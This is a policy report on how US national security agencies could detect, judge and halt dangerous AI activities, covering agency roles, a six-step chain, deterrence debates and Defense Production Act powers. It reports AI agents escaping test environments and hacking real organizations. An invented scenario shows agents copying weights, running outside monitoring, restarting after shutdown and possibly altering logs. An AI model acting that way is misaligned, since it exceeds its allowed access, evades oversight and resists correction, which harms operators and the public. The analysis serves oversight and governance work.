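# US national security agencies in AI governance and their capacity to halt dangerous AI activities

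## The agencies, and the steps needed to stop a dangerous AI activity

The US national security community consists of the military, the intelligence agencies, and the federal offices responsible for homeland security, nuclear weapons, export control and diplomacy. For decades these offices mostly bought artificial intelligence, funded research on it and studied other countries' use of it. In 2026 they took a larger part in governing it, from testing new models to advising companies on accidents. Some researchers want them to go further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls on them to "build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities" and to prepare for international agreements.

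A halt stops a specified AI activity. It can be as small as taking one model offline or as large as ending the training of the most capable models worldwide. Barnett and Scher favor a worldwide halt, and use the term "off switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of carrying it out once governments decide to.

### The agencies and their ordinary work

No single federal office leads on AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organization that places specialists in federal offices, covers more than a dozen offices and predicts that the list will keep changing. The table below lists each agency's ordinary responsibilities, along with the new AI tasks that several received in 2026. The right-hand column gives the most obvious way each could help stop a dangerous AI activity.

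| Office | Ordinary remit | Possible contribution to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff, including the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Advise the President and coordinate the agencies | Getting a decision made |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | Runs the armed forces; sets the rules for military AI | Control over its own systems and contracts |
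| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects foreign signals intelligence; protects classified and military networks | Warning from abroad; cyber specialists |
| Cyber Command | Directs military operations in cyberspace | Disrupting systems abroad |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Coordinates the intelligence agencies | One joint assessment of the danger |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Collects and analyzes foreign intelligence | Knowledge of foreign projects |
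| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates cyber intrusions and enforces computer-crime law | Investigation inside the country |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks; advises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure | Warning and helping those affected |
| Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, scientific research, supercomputing | Classified testing; weapons expertise |
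| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Controls exports of civilian goods with military uses | Limits on the supply of AI chips |
| Treasury | Protects the banking and finance sector | A direct line to the banks |
| State Department | Diplomacy, including arms control | Contact with allies and rivals |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance | Knowledge of what a model can do |

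Some of these offices share leaders. The director of NSA, which is part of the Department of War, also commands Cyber Command. As of June 2026, Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting National Security Advisor.

CAISI is a civilian tester inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mission statement, it is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Companies take part voluntarily, through agreements with the center. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that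 in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment.

The center's new name reflects President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", or SI, which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. CAISI has likewise become CAISSI, and NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. In these documents, the term covers the AI systems that companies already train and sell, whether or not they surpass people.

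No agency in the table is ordinarily responsible for supervising how an American company trains its models. The NSA and the CIA are the best equipped to gather hidden information, but they work against foreign targets, and much of the most advanced AI development takes place in the United States.

### Five things one might want to stop

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned. A training run is the computation that produces or improves them. Deployment means making the trained model available for use, whether to customers or only inside the company. Both need compute, the processing power that specialized chips in data centers supply. Barnett and Scher note that training at the frontier, the highest level of capability reached so far, takes many thousands of advanced chips. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer. The model is also easy to copy,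 since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Stopping a training run, which is large, slow and tied to a place, is therefore a very different task for a government from stopping the use of a copied model.

A domestic training run is in principle the easiest activity to stop, because it takes place in a data center under American law and its developer can end it by stopping the jobs. The power to stop training is useful because AI can cause harm before it is released. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), observed that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

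Stopping a deployment means withdrawing a model from its users. Outsiders notice when paying customers lose access, but may not when only the company's own staff do. In both cases the developer still has the weights and can switch the model on again.

An order to a developer cannot recall copies of stolen or published weights that other people hold. For example, CAISI has tested two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, according to NIST. Such tests can help officials understand what a model can do and prepare defenses, but they cannot take the model out of circulation.

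A system may also run outside its developer's control. Many models now work as agents, which receive a goal and software tools and then take long series of actions with little supervision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that during the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. An escape becomes a loss of control when people can no longer correct the system or shut it down.

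Finally, the target may be a foreign project, beyond the reach of American courts and inspectors. Agencies can watch it, restrict its supply of chips, negotiate about it or sabotage it. In one of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

### The chain of capabilities

Whatever the target, a halt depends on six things:

1. Notice the activity. Somebody has to learn of the run, the copy or the escape while there is still time to do something about it.
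2. Judge the danger. The signs may point to a real threat, to an ordinary software fault or to a human attacker.
3. Have the authority to act, either through a legal power or through the consent of whoever owns the machines.
4. Act. This takes people who can reach the right chips, accounts and network connections.
5. Confirm that the activity has stopped, everywhere it was going on.
6. Keep others from continuing it, including rivals, thieves and the original developer a week later.

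Barnett and Scher list the capabilities of an off switch more briefly, as monitoring, evaluation and enforcement. Enforcement is worth splitting up because it can fail in separate ways. An agency may have the legal power but no technicians, or it may shut down one data center while a copy of the AI runs in another.

The six steps work in series, so the whole effort fails if any one of them fails. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, independent of the others, all six would succeed only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This figure is purely illustrative, and real failures are not independent, because officials who learn of an activity late also have to judge it in a hurry. But it suggests why a large improvement in a single capability, such as intelligence collection, may do little to improve the overall chance of success.

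The weak step also varies by target. When a domestic company is willing to cooperate, stopping a training run is simple, and the hard parts are noticing the danger and judging it. The publication of a model's weights is easy to notice, but agencies can do little about it afterwards. A foreign project is hard to detect and stop, and it is hard to verify afterwards that it has stopped.

### A Friday evening

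This section illustrates the steps with an invented case, based on the kind of accident covered in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This threshold is much lower than the one for loss of control, but a control incident can lead to loss of control.

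At seven on a Friday evening, a monitoring program at an American AI company raises an alert about an internal model, newer than anything the company sells. The model has been working on research code for days as a group of agents. Some of them have copied weights to a storage account unrelated to their task, and a process that no employee started is running the model on chips outside the monitored cluster. An engineer cuts off the agents' access. Twenty minutes later, the process is running again from a different machine.

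At this point only the company knows about the problem, and its staff may have learned of it from another AI system. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models in test environments. Johnson, who reports the testimony, adds that the usual reason is the volume of data. The engineer has to tell the head of security, who has to tell the chief executive. The foreign intelligence work of NSA and the CIA is unlikely to reveal a stray process in an American data center, so Washington finds out when someone at the company calls.

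NIST, NSA and CISA include "Notify Government" among their ten practices, but the practices are not binding. Federal rules that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents were still pending in late September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Such rules might also fit control incidents poorly, because the three agencies point out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

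It is also unclear whom the company should call. CAISI is the industry's usual contact, but for testing and research. CISA handles cyber defense, the FBI investigates intrusions, and NSA has a center dedicated to AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that passage to a NIST workshop in May 2026, in *AI Incident Management*. Six months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

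Suppose that by nine o'clock the right officials are on the line. To judge the danger, they need to know whether a complete set of weights left the company, what the model can do, and whether a person caused it to act this way. The last point affects who should lead. If an attacker slipped instructions to the agents or planted a backdoor in the model, the three agencies do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have a culprit to look for. CAISI may have tested the company's earlier models but never seen this one. NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have experts who could help, but the evidence is in the company's logs. There is also no common scale of severity. The three agencies advise each organization to set its own criteria and leave severity scores for future work.

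An event in November 2026 gives some idea of how long judgment can take. On the 13th, a reported telecommunications failure stopped all flights in the United States. When a reporter asked whether AI might be responsible, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, replied that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point" (quoted by Hendrix). Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that by the 17th CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, could say there was no link to a cyberattack. That took four days, in which a model that copies itself could do a good deal, and ruling out an attack does not rule out an AI error.

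Authority is simple if the company cooperates, because the chief executive can order a shutdown without asking anyone. The new federal guidance calls for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart, once they have heard the risks. But the executive may hesitate, because the alert could be false, a shutdown could set work back by weeks, and a competitor may be close behind. Officials would then need the legal power to compel the company, and somebody willing to use it. Whether they have that power is contested. The White House Chief of Staff, the National Security Advisor and the National Cyber Director all have some claim to take part in the decision. So does the DNI, Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose in October to lead a new federal AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The decision to override a major company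 would probably go to the President, who would have to understand the problem first. CISA has begun to prepare for that kind of briefing in its own field. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and about the agency's ability to respond.

The company's engineers then have to end the jobs, cancel the agents' passwords and keys, and disconnect the cluster. If the stray process has moved to rented machines, the cloud provider has to freeze the account. If it has entered other organizations' systems, CISA and the FBI would need to find and warn them. Stopping a copy on a foreign server would require another government's help, sought through the State Department, or an operation by Cyber Command. A sudden shutdown can also destroy traces that investigators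 need later.

The government's plans for cyberattacks help only in part. In its draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, CISA (2025) organizes the federal effort into asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the response of the affected entity, and says the plan is not a step-by-step manual. When the threat is a company's own AI activity, that company is also the affected entity.

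By Saturday morning the process shows no activity, but it may have moved rather than stopped. Confirming that it has stopped requires accounting for every copy of the weights, checking records of outgoing traffic (which the agents could have altered) and searching for anything that would restart the process. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to map such channels in advance and to verify containment before agents resume work. If only the company makes these checks, the government has to take its word for the results. An independent check needs outside engineers with full access on a weekend, and they may be hard to find. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the past year.

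On Monday the company wants to restart. A competitor that doesn't know what happened is training a similar model by a similar method. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The competitor needs that safety knowledge quickly. If the method is at fault, stopping one company only delays the danger until the next one reaches the same point. If that next company is in China, the government would have to use its tools for stopping foreign projects. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include what emergency plan would suit companies and governments, and which compute must be monitored after a halt begins.

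### Kinds of evidence

No one can test the whole chain of steps in an experiment, least of all the international part. The available evidence is of several kinds and covers individual steps.

Strategic arguments can clarify which capabilities would matter and under what assumptions, but they rest on forecasts that nobody can yet check. Legal analysis can identify the powers that statutes grant, although a court may read a statute differently once the government uses it against an AI company. Official documents establish which office has a task, but not whether it has the people and equipment to carry it out.

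Actual orders, company pauses and export enforcement are stronger evidence because they involve real agencies, companies and resistance. But there are few of them, and most concern something narrower than a runaway system. Technical studies can measure what an observer can detect under stated conditions, such as a data center's power use. Treaty designs and the history of arms control are relevant to the last two steps, confirming a stop and binding others to it, to the extent that chips and model weights resemble the missiles and nuclear material covered by earlier agreements. Exercises most closely resemble the Friday evening described above and can expose confusion about who decides, but players know that their mistakes will have no real consequences. Surveys can add what practitioners expect of their own institutions.

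## Strategic arguments for and against giving these agencies the means to halt AI

### The off switch as an option

Barnett and Scher believe that governments should eventually halt frontier AI everywhere, for decades if necessary, until researchers understand these systems well enough to continue safely. They concede that the political will for such a halt does not exist, so their main request is a smaller one, that governments build the off switch in advance.

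Building the means to halt AI requires less agreement than adopting a moratorium. A government that expects AI to go well may still want to be able to stop one dangerous system, and it can build that ability without committing itself to a moratorium. Barnett and Scher imagine an off switch with several levels, which differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. The most basic version they mention would work only within the United States. The most extensive would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop all dangerous development and deployment worldwide. A full halt could begin with an emergency response, continue as a pause of months to years, and end in a long moratorium. They consider emergency measures insufficient by themselves because researchers would still not know how to build the next system safely.

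Supporters of giving agencies the means to halt AI want governments to start early because halting it may later become impossible. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, and nobody can recall published model weights. A government that waits for consensus may therefore act too late. This argument depends on forecasts about technology, but not on any particular probability of extinction.

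The option also has drawbacks. Officials would have to monitor companies and chips, and a false alarm could stop valuable work unnecessarily. Barnett and Scher worry that hackers, or a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend), might use the off switch to shut down other AI systems.

A government could also abuse the power to stop AI. A president might shut down a company because its owners support the opposition, or because a favored contractor wants the company's customers. Barnett and Scher accept that centralized control of compute creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. They propose that many countries enforce a halt together, under rules that bind all of them equally. This safeguard suits an international off switch better than a domestic one, which American agencies could probably build sooner. Other countries cannot protect a Californian company from its own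 government, so protection would have to come from courts, Congress, published criteria and orders that expire. Barnett and Scher leave open who should control the off switch and how to prevent anyone from hijacking it.

Another worry is that a halt by the United States alone would hand the lead to China. Barnett and Scher agree that such a halt could not last, since other countries would eventually catch up, but they see it as a possible first step. Because the United States would be giving something up, the halt would signal that Washington takes the danger seriously, and the American lead would provide time to negotiate. The length of that lead is uncertain. In 2025 the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought the two countries were probably only months apart, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). If the lead is six months and the negotiations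 take two years, China could be ahead for eighteen months. Barnett and Scher say that with a small lead the two countries would probably have to stop together.

They also argue that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, by which they mean AI that far surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity. The administration uses the term much more loosely. They think such a system would probably be misaligned, in which case it would be as deadly coming from an American laboratory as from a Chinese one. This argument will not reassure readers who expect developers to keep control of the system. But the worry about China mainly concerns a long halt to all frontier training, since taking one escaped model offline for a weekend would give China almost no advantage.

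### Four scenarios and their ratings

Barnett and Scher compare their preferred future with three others. In a US national project, the government takes increasing control of American AI development and races to build superintelligence, hoping to gain enough advantage to restrict everyone else's AI. In the light-touch scenario, company leaders stay in charge and the government intervenes little, which was roughly the situation when they wrote in May 2025. In the threat of sabotage scenario, countries keep each other's AI weak by threatening to damage it.

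They rate each scenario for four dangers. One is misuse, which covers catastrophes that people cause with AI, for example by making biological weapons. Another is lock-in, in which harmful values or rulers become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
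| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgment. They say the ratings follow mainly from the general description of each scenario, and they give no calculation. An appendix lists the premises behind their views, and several correspond to ratings in the table. They assume that aligning advanced AI is a hard technical problem, which explains the high ratings for loss of control wherever development continues at speed. They expect defenses to fail against some AI-enabled weapons, especially biological ones, so they rate misuse as high under a light touch. They also expect China to notice an American bid for dominance and perhaps threaten war over it. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy would lower the loss-of-control ratings for the national project and the light touch, which would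 remove much of the case against both.

The top row also depends on the premise that a worldwide halt is politically and technically feasible. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the risk ratings do not include the chance of failure. A halt that broke down, with secret projects on several sides, might well deserve a high rating for the risk of war. Even a successful halt might require force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, wrote that countries in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

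The scenarios can also turn into one another. A national project that found its own strategy too dangerous could lead a halt instead, and it would have fewer separate developers to stop. Rivals that threaten sabotage might agree to inspections to avoid mistakes, and those inspections would form part of an off switch.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat-of-sabotage scenario closely follows *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument, which has five steps:

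1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would fear for their survival. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
2. Rivals therefore watch each other's projects. They can do so because frontier training needs huge data centers and security at most AI companies is lax.
3. They prepare ways to disrupt a project. These range from covertly degrading a training run to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes.
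4. They make the threat credible by signaling what would provoke them and how they would escalate.
5. Each country expects sabotage if it races, and so holds back.

In the United States, NSA and the CIA would presumably do most of the watching, and Cyber Command would prepare much of the disruption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, points out that it works against a race in one important respect, because mutual deterrence slows both countries, whereas a racing country tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up.

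Critics doubt that countries can monitor each other's AI progress reliably. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are fairly visible but reveal only part of a country's progress. Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a threat and set off an attack. They might also miss a new design that puts China far ahead. Spying adds to the tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

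Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They want to improve visibility through measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from Barnett and Scher's institute, MIRI, David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because countries would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that a country can begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That might work while training remains in a few large data centers, but it would not have caught the kind of advance that DeepSeek made.

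Commentators also disagree about what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this trigger leaves very little time to respond, and that companies will approach full automation gradually, so no single step will clearly cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no one has tested the threat.

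The comparison is limited because everyone would notice an attack that shut down the power grid, while a rival may be unable to tell whether a laboratory has automated 80 or 100 percent of its research. Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders could more easily check whether a country had crossed that line, but countries would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI for longer.

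The third dispute concerns what sabotage could achieve and how far it would escalate. Developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat of a delay may also be too weak to deter a country from continuing its program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a country that gives up its program loses much the same thing it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on. They also fear that each side would study the other with near-paranoia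 and stay ready to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful without stopping a rival. A series of small, escalating attacks would show how seriously a country takes the matter, make the riskiest methods less attractive, and force the rival to spend money on protection. This defense is reasonable, but it accepts that sabotage may only delay the rival. A delay gives governments time to negotiate or prepare, and if they do neither, the danger returns. The rival's protection might also make its data centers safe from hackers and saboteurs, leaving only missile threats, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

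In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely Chinese sabotage is to make the United States back down if it leads in AI. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage delays American development by at least six months. If that happens too, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. The inputs are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 percent.

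Whether this outcome is desirable depends, as Delaney notes, on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Some specialists reject the premise that military AI will transform deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a good deal of "hype" in such claims and uses Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example.

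An American agency that helps AI companies protect their model weights also affects how well deterrence by sabotage would work, whether or not it intends to. This kind of deterrence requires security that keeps out terrorists but lets rival governments look in and, if necessary, interfere. Its supporters might leave AI companies somewhat exposed and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who wants the United States to win an AI race would instead harden the data centers and spread training over many sites.

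### A national project

Barnett and Scher, who consider the national project reckless, attribute versions of it to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The government would protect American laboratories from theft and keep advanced chips from adversaries. It would then merge the leading companies' work or back one of them, and use AI to speed up AI research. If its lead were large enough, the United States could shut down dangerous projects elsewhere and offer other countries a share of the benefits. The plan's advantages are that one organization could apply the same safeguards everywhere, fewer people would have access to dangerous models, and authoritarian governments would not be the first to get superintelligence.

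Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure that could defeat a national project to build superintelligence, including too small a lead, war, misalignment and a seizure of power at home. Even if the United States built superintelligence, it might not gain the control it wants. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and notes that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. This weakens the case for a national project. It also weakens the case for sabotage, because a country with a secure nuclear arsenal has less reason to fear a rival's AI.

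The most common objection is that security agencies would speed up the race they are supposed to make safer. Other governments would probably see a national AI project as a new Manhattan Project and start their own. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. The United States had the bomb to itself for only four years, and the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even.

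This objection also applies to an off switch. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that export controls, protection of model weights and knowledge of foreign AI would help both a national project and an off switch. An observer in Beijing who saw American agencies pursuing all three could not tell whether they were meant for a national project or an off switch. The agencies could make their intentions clearer by accepting limits on American projects as well. Without such limits, China has little reason to believe that the aim is safety.

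Military priorities may also change how much risk officials accept. An agency whose main task is to stay ahead of China will find it hard to recommend that the United States stop developing AI. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that societies developed formal risk thresholds for nuclear and defense systems during the Cold War, but that governments have not agreed on any for AI. They want the public to help set these thresholds, and warn that the pursuit of national security can weaken them.

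Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to correct. In a classified project, outside researchers cannot examine the models or dispute the safety tests, and employees who see a problem have fewer people to tell. Barnett and Scher ask how a national project would discover that its strategy was too dangerous, particularly if its leaders would then have to give up power. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because published details of a model's weapons knowledge could help attackers. But one office could judge the danger while another builds or buys the system, which would remove one reason to play down bad news.

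### A light touch, defense and resilience

Supporters of a light-touch approach would leave AI development to companies. They argue that the public would get the economic benefits sooner and that China would have less reason for alarm than if the Pentagon were in charge. Some also argue that several competing developers would spread power more evenly than one government project. They would counter misuse with better defenses, such as screening for dangerous pathogens. Barnett and Scher doubt that defenses can keep up with every new weapon. They also expect foreign governments to steal models from companies with weak security, and think the US government will intervene once AI clearly affects the balance of power. The growing role of American agencies in 2026 is consistent with their prediction of government intervention, although most of the new arrangements are voluntary.

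A government can do much more than this without preparing a halt. In December 2024, Stanford's Hoover Institution published *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a national security agenda for AI. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) observe that most people then understood AI safety as checking private companies' products. They want the government to also use the most advanced AI to find out what dangerous enemies could do with it, and then to prepare countermeasures. One of the four contributors is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

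According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the agenda would have the government form a large partnership with AI companies, whose expertise it depends on. The government would also cooperate closely with a core group of allies on defense, with other AI-producing countries, and with the wider group of countries worried about the risks. The summary also calls for governments to be able to evaluate powerful open-weight models independently before anyone deploys them.

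These measures would mainly help agencies notice and judge a danger, and would not in themselves let them stop a training run. They may make a run harder to stop, because a government that depends on a company for its defense will hesitate to shut down that company's models. The race objection also applies, because American researchers have to develop some of the same capabilities to learn what an enemy could do with advanced AI, and a foreign government may not believe that these capabilities are only for defense.

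Mazarr offers a more developed alternative, based on a different forecast. Superintelligence will probably come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country will face a single moment when it must strike or submit. The more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a homemade pathogen, an attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that causes harm on its own. The escapes from test environments that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 fit this description. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep pace in AI and, above all, make its society more resilient.

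Other researchers at RAND, the policy research organization where Mazarr works, have reached similar conclusions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* treats the contest with China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If that is right, a short American pause would do less harm than it would in a sprint, although a long one could still be damaging.

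Making AI infrastructure more resilient can make AI harder to halt. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening the infrastructure so that no enemy can destroy it in one attack. Hidden and dispersed data centers would be harder for international inspectors to find if governments later agreed to a halt. The strategy also depends heavily on the forecast of gradual progress. If AI research suddenly accelerated without human involvement, stronger power grids and hospitals would help with the consequences but would not slow the research.

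### Arguments that do not depend on extinction

Part of the case for giving the agencies this power does not depend on the risk of human extinction from AI, which many readers doubt or think too small to guide policy. Barnett and Scher argue that an off switch would also help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorized use. A government could want to stop an AI agent that is breaking into hospitals, for example, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

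Some measures also make sense whichever side of the dispute over sabotage is right. Delaney recommends research on how countries could verify an agreement if they ever wanted one, technical work on alignment, and closer government monitoring of American AI research. The Hoover proposal for independent testing of open-weight models is another such measure, since officials have to understand a model before they can prepare for its misuse.

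Another argument is about competition. Brian Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 that firms and countries that handle AI accidents well could overtake those that reached advanced AI first. On this view, an emergency stop is part of ordinary risk management. A company that can isolate a faulty system in an hour loses less than one that needs a week, and its customers may trust it with more important work.

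The case for a worldwide moratorium of several decades depends much more on Barnett and Scher's premises than the case for an emergency halt does. Such a moratorium would delay new medicines and economic growth, and require intrusive monitoring for a generation. Few people would accept those drawbacks to prevent cyberattacks alone, when narrower measures might be enough. People who support an emergency halt may also disagree about who should control it. A skeptic of the premises may want the government to be able to stop an escaped agent immediately, but still want a judge to review the order within days.

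## Legal analysis of the powers to stop AI training or release

No American statute lets an official stop an AI training run because the run is dangerous. An agency that wanted to stop one would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as wartime production or foreign trade. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that existing laws would not allow the executive branch to license the creation and release of frontier models. Several of the laws could still support a narrower order, but which ones depends on what the government wants to stop.

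### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the President could direct industry during the Korean War. Three of its seven parts, called titles, remain. Title I covers priority orders and the allocation of goods, Title III covers subsidies, and Title VII covers various other powers, including one to collect information. The power to requisition property expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

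Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, an agency can attach a priority rating to an order, which the supplier must then fill ahead of unrated work. Six departments hold this power, and Commerce has it for most goods and services outside food, energy, health, transport and water, so an order covering AI chips would normally come from Commerce. Agencies can issue rated orders without public rulemaking and do so regularly, including for software.

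Title I also allows the President to make companies accept contracts and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the allocation power since. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways Commerce could use Title I to halt work on dangerous frontier models. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or order the other companies to prioritize different work over those models. They consider this a more aggressive use of the Act than any before it.

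It is hard to predict how a court would react. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. The hardest question was whether the government can force a company to provide a product it does not make. A halt would avoid that problem, because the company would only have to stop working. But critics of President Biden's use of the DPA argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that objection applies much more strongly to a halt. Bullock and colleagues find the objection unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. Their argument supports an order to test a model more than it supports an order to shut one down.

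Biden had relied on section 705, in Title VII, under which the Commerce Department can demand information by regulation or subpoena. From January 2024 the department required developers of powerful models to report safety test results. Biden's order also covered training runs and the protection of model weights. Although the order is no longer in force, section 705 remains law and could help officials notice a domestic training run and judge the danger. It gives them no power to stop anything.

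In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argues that even these reports went beyond the Act. On this reading, section 705 covers only information the government needs to carry out the rest of the DPA, but Biden's order cited broad social harms such as bias and job losses. Mehra would accept a similar demand if the President tied it to a specific foreign threat and a concrete defense need. Bullock and colleagues think the legal arguments against Biden's order were weak, but they concede that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. Earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a single point in time.

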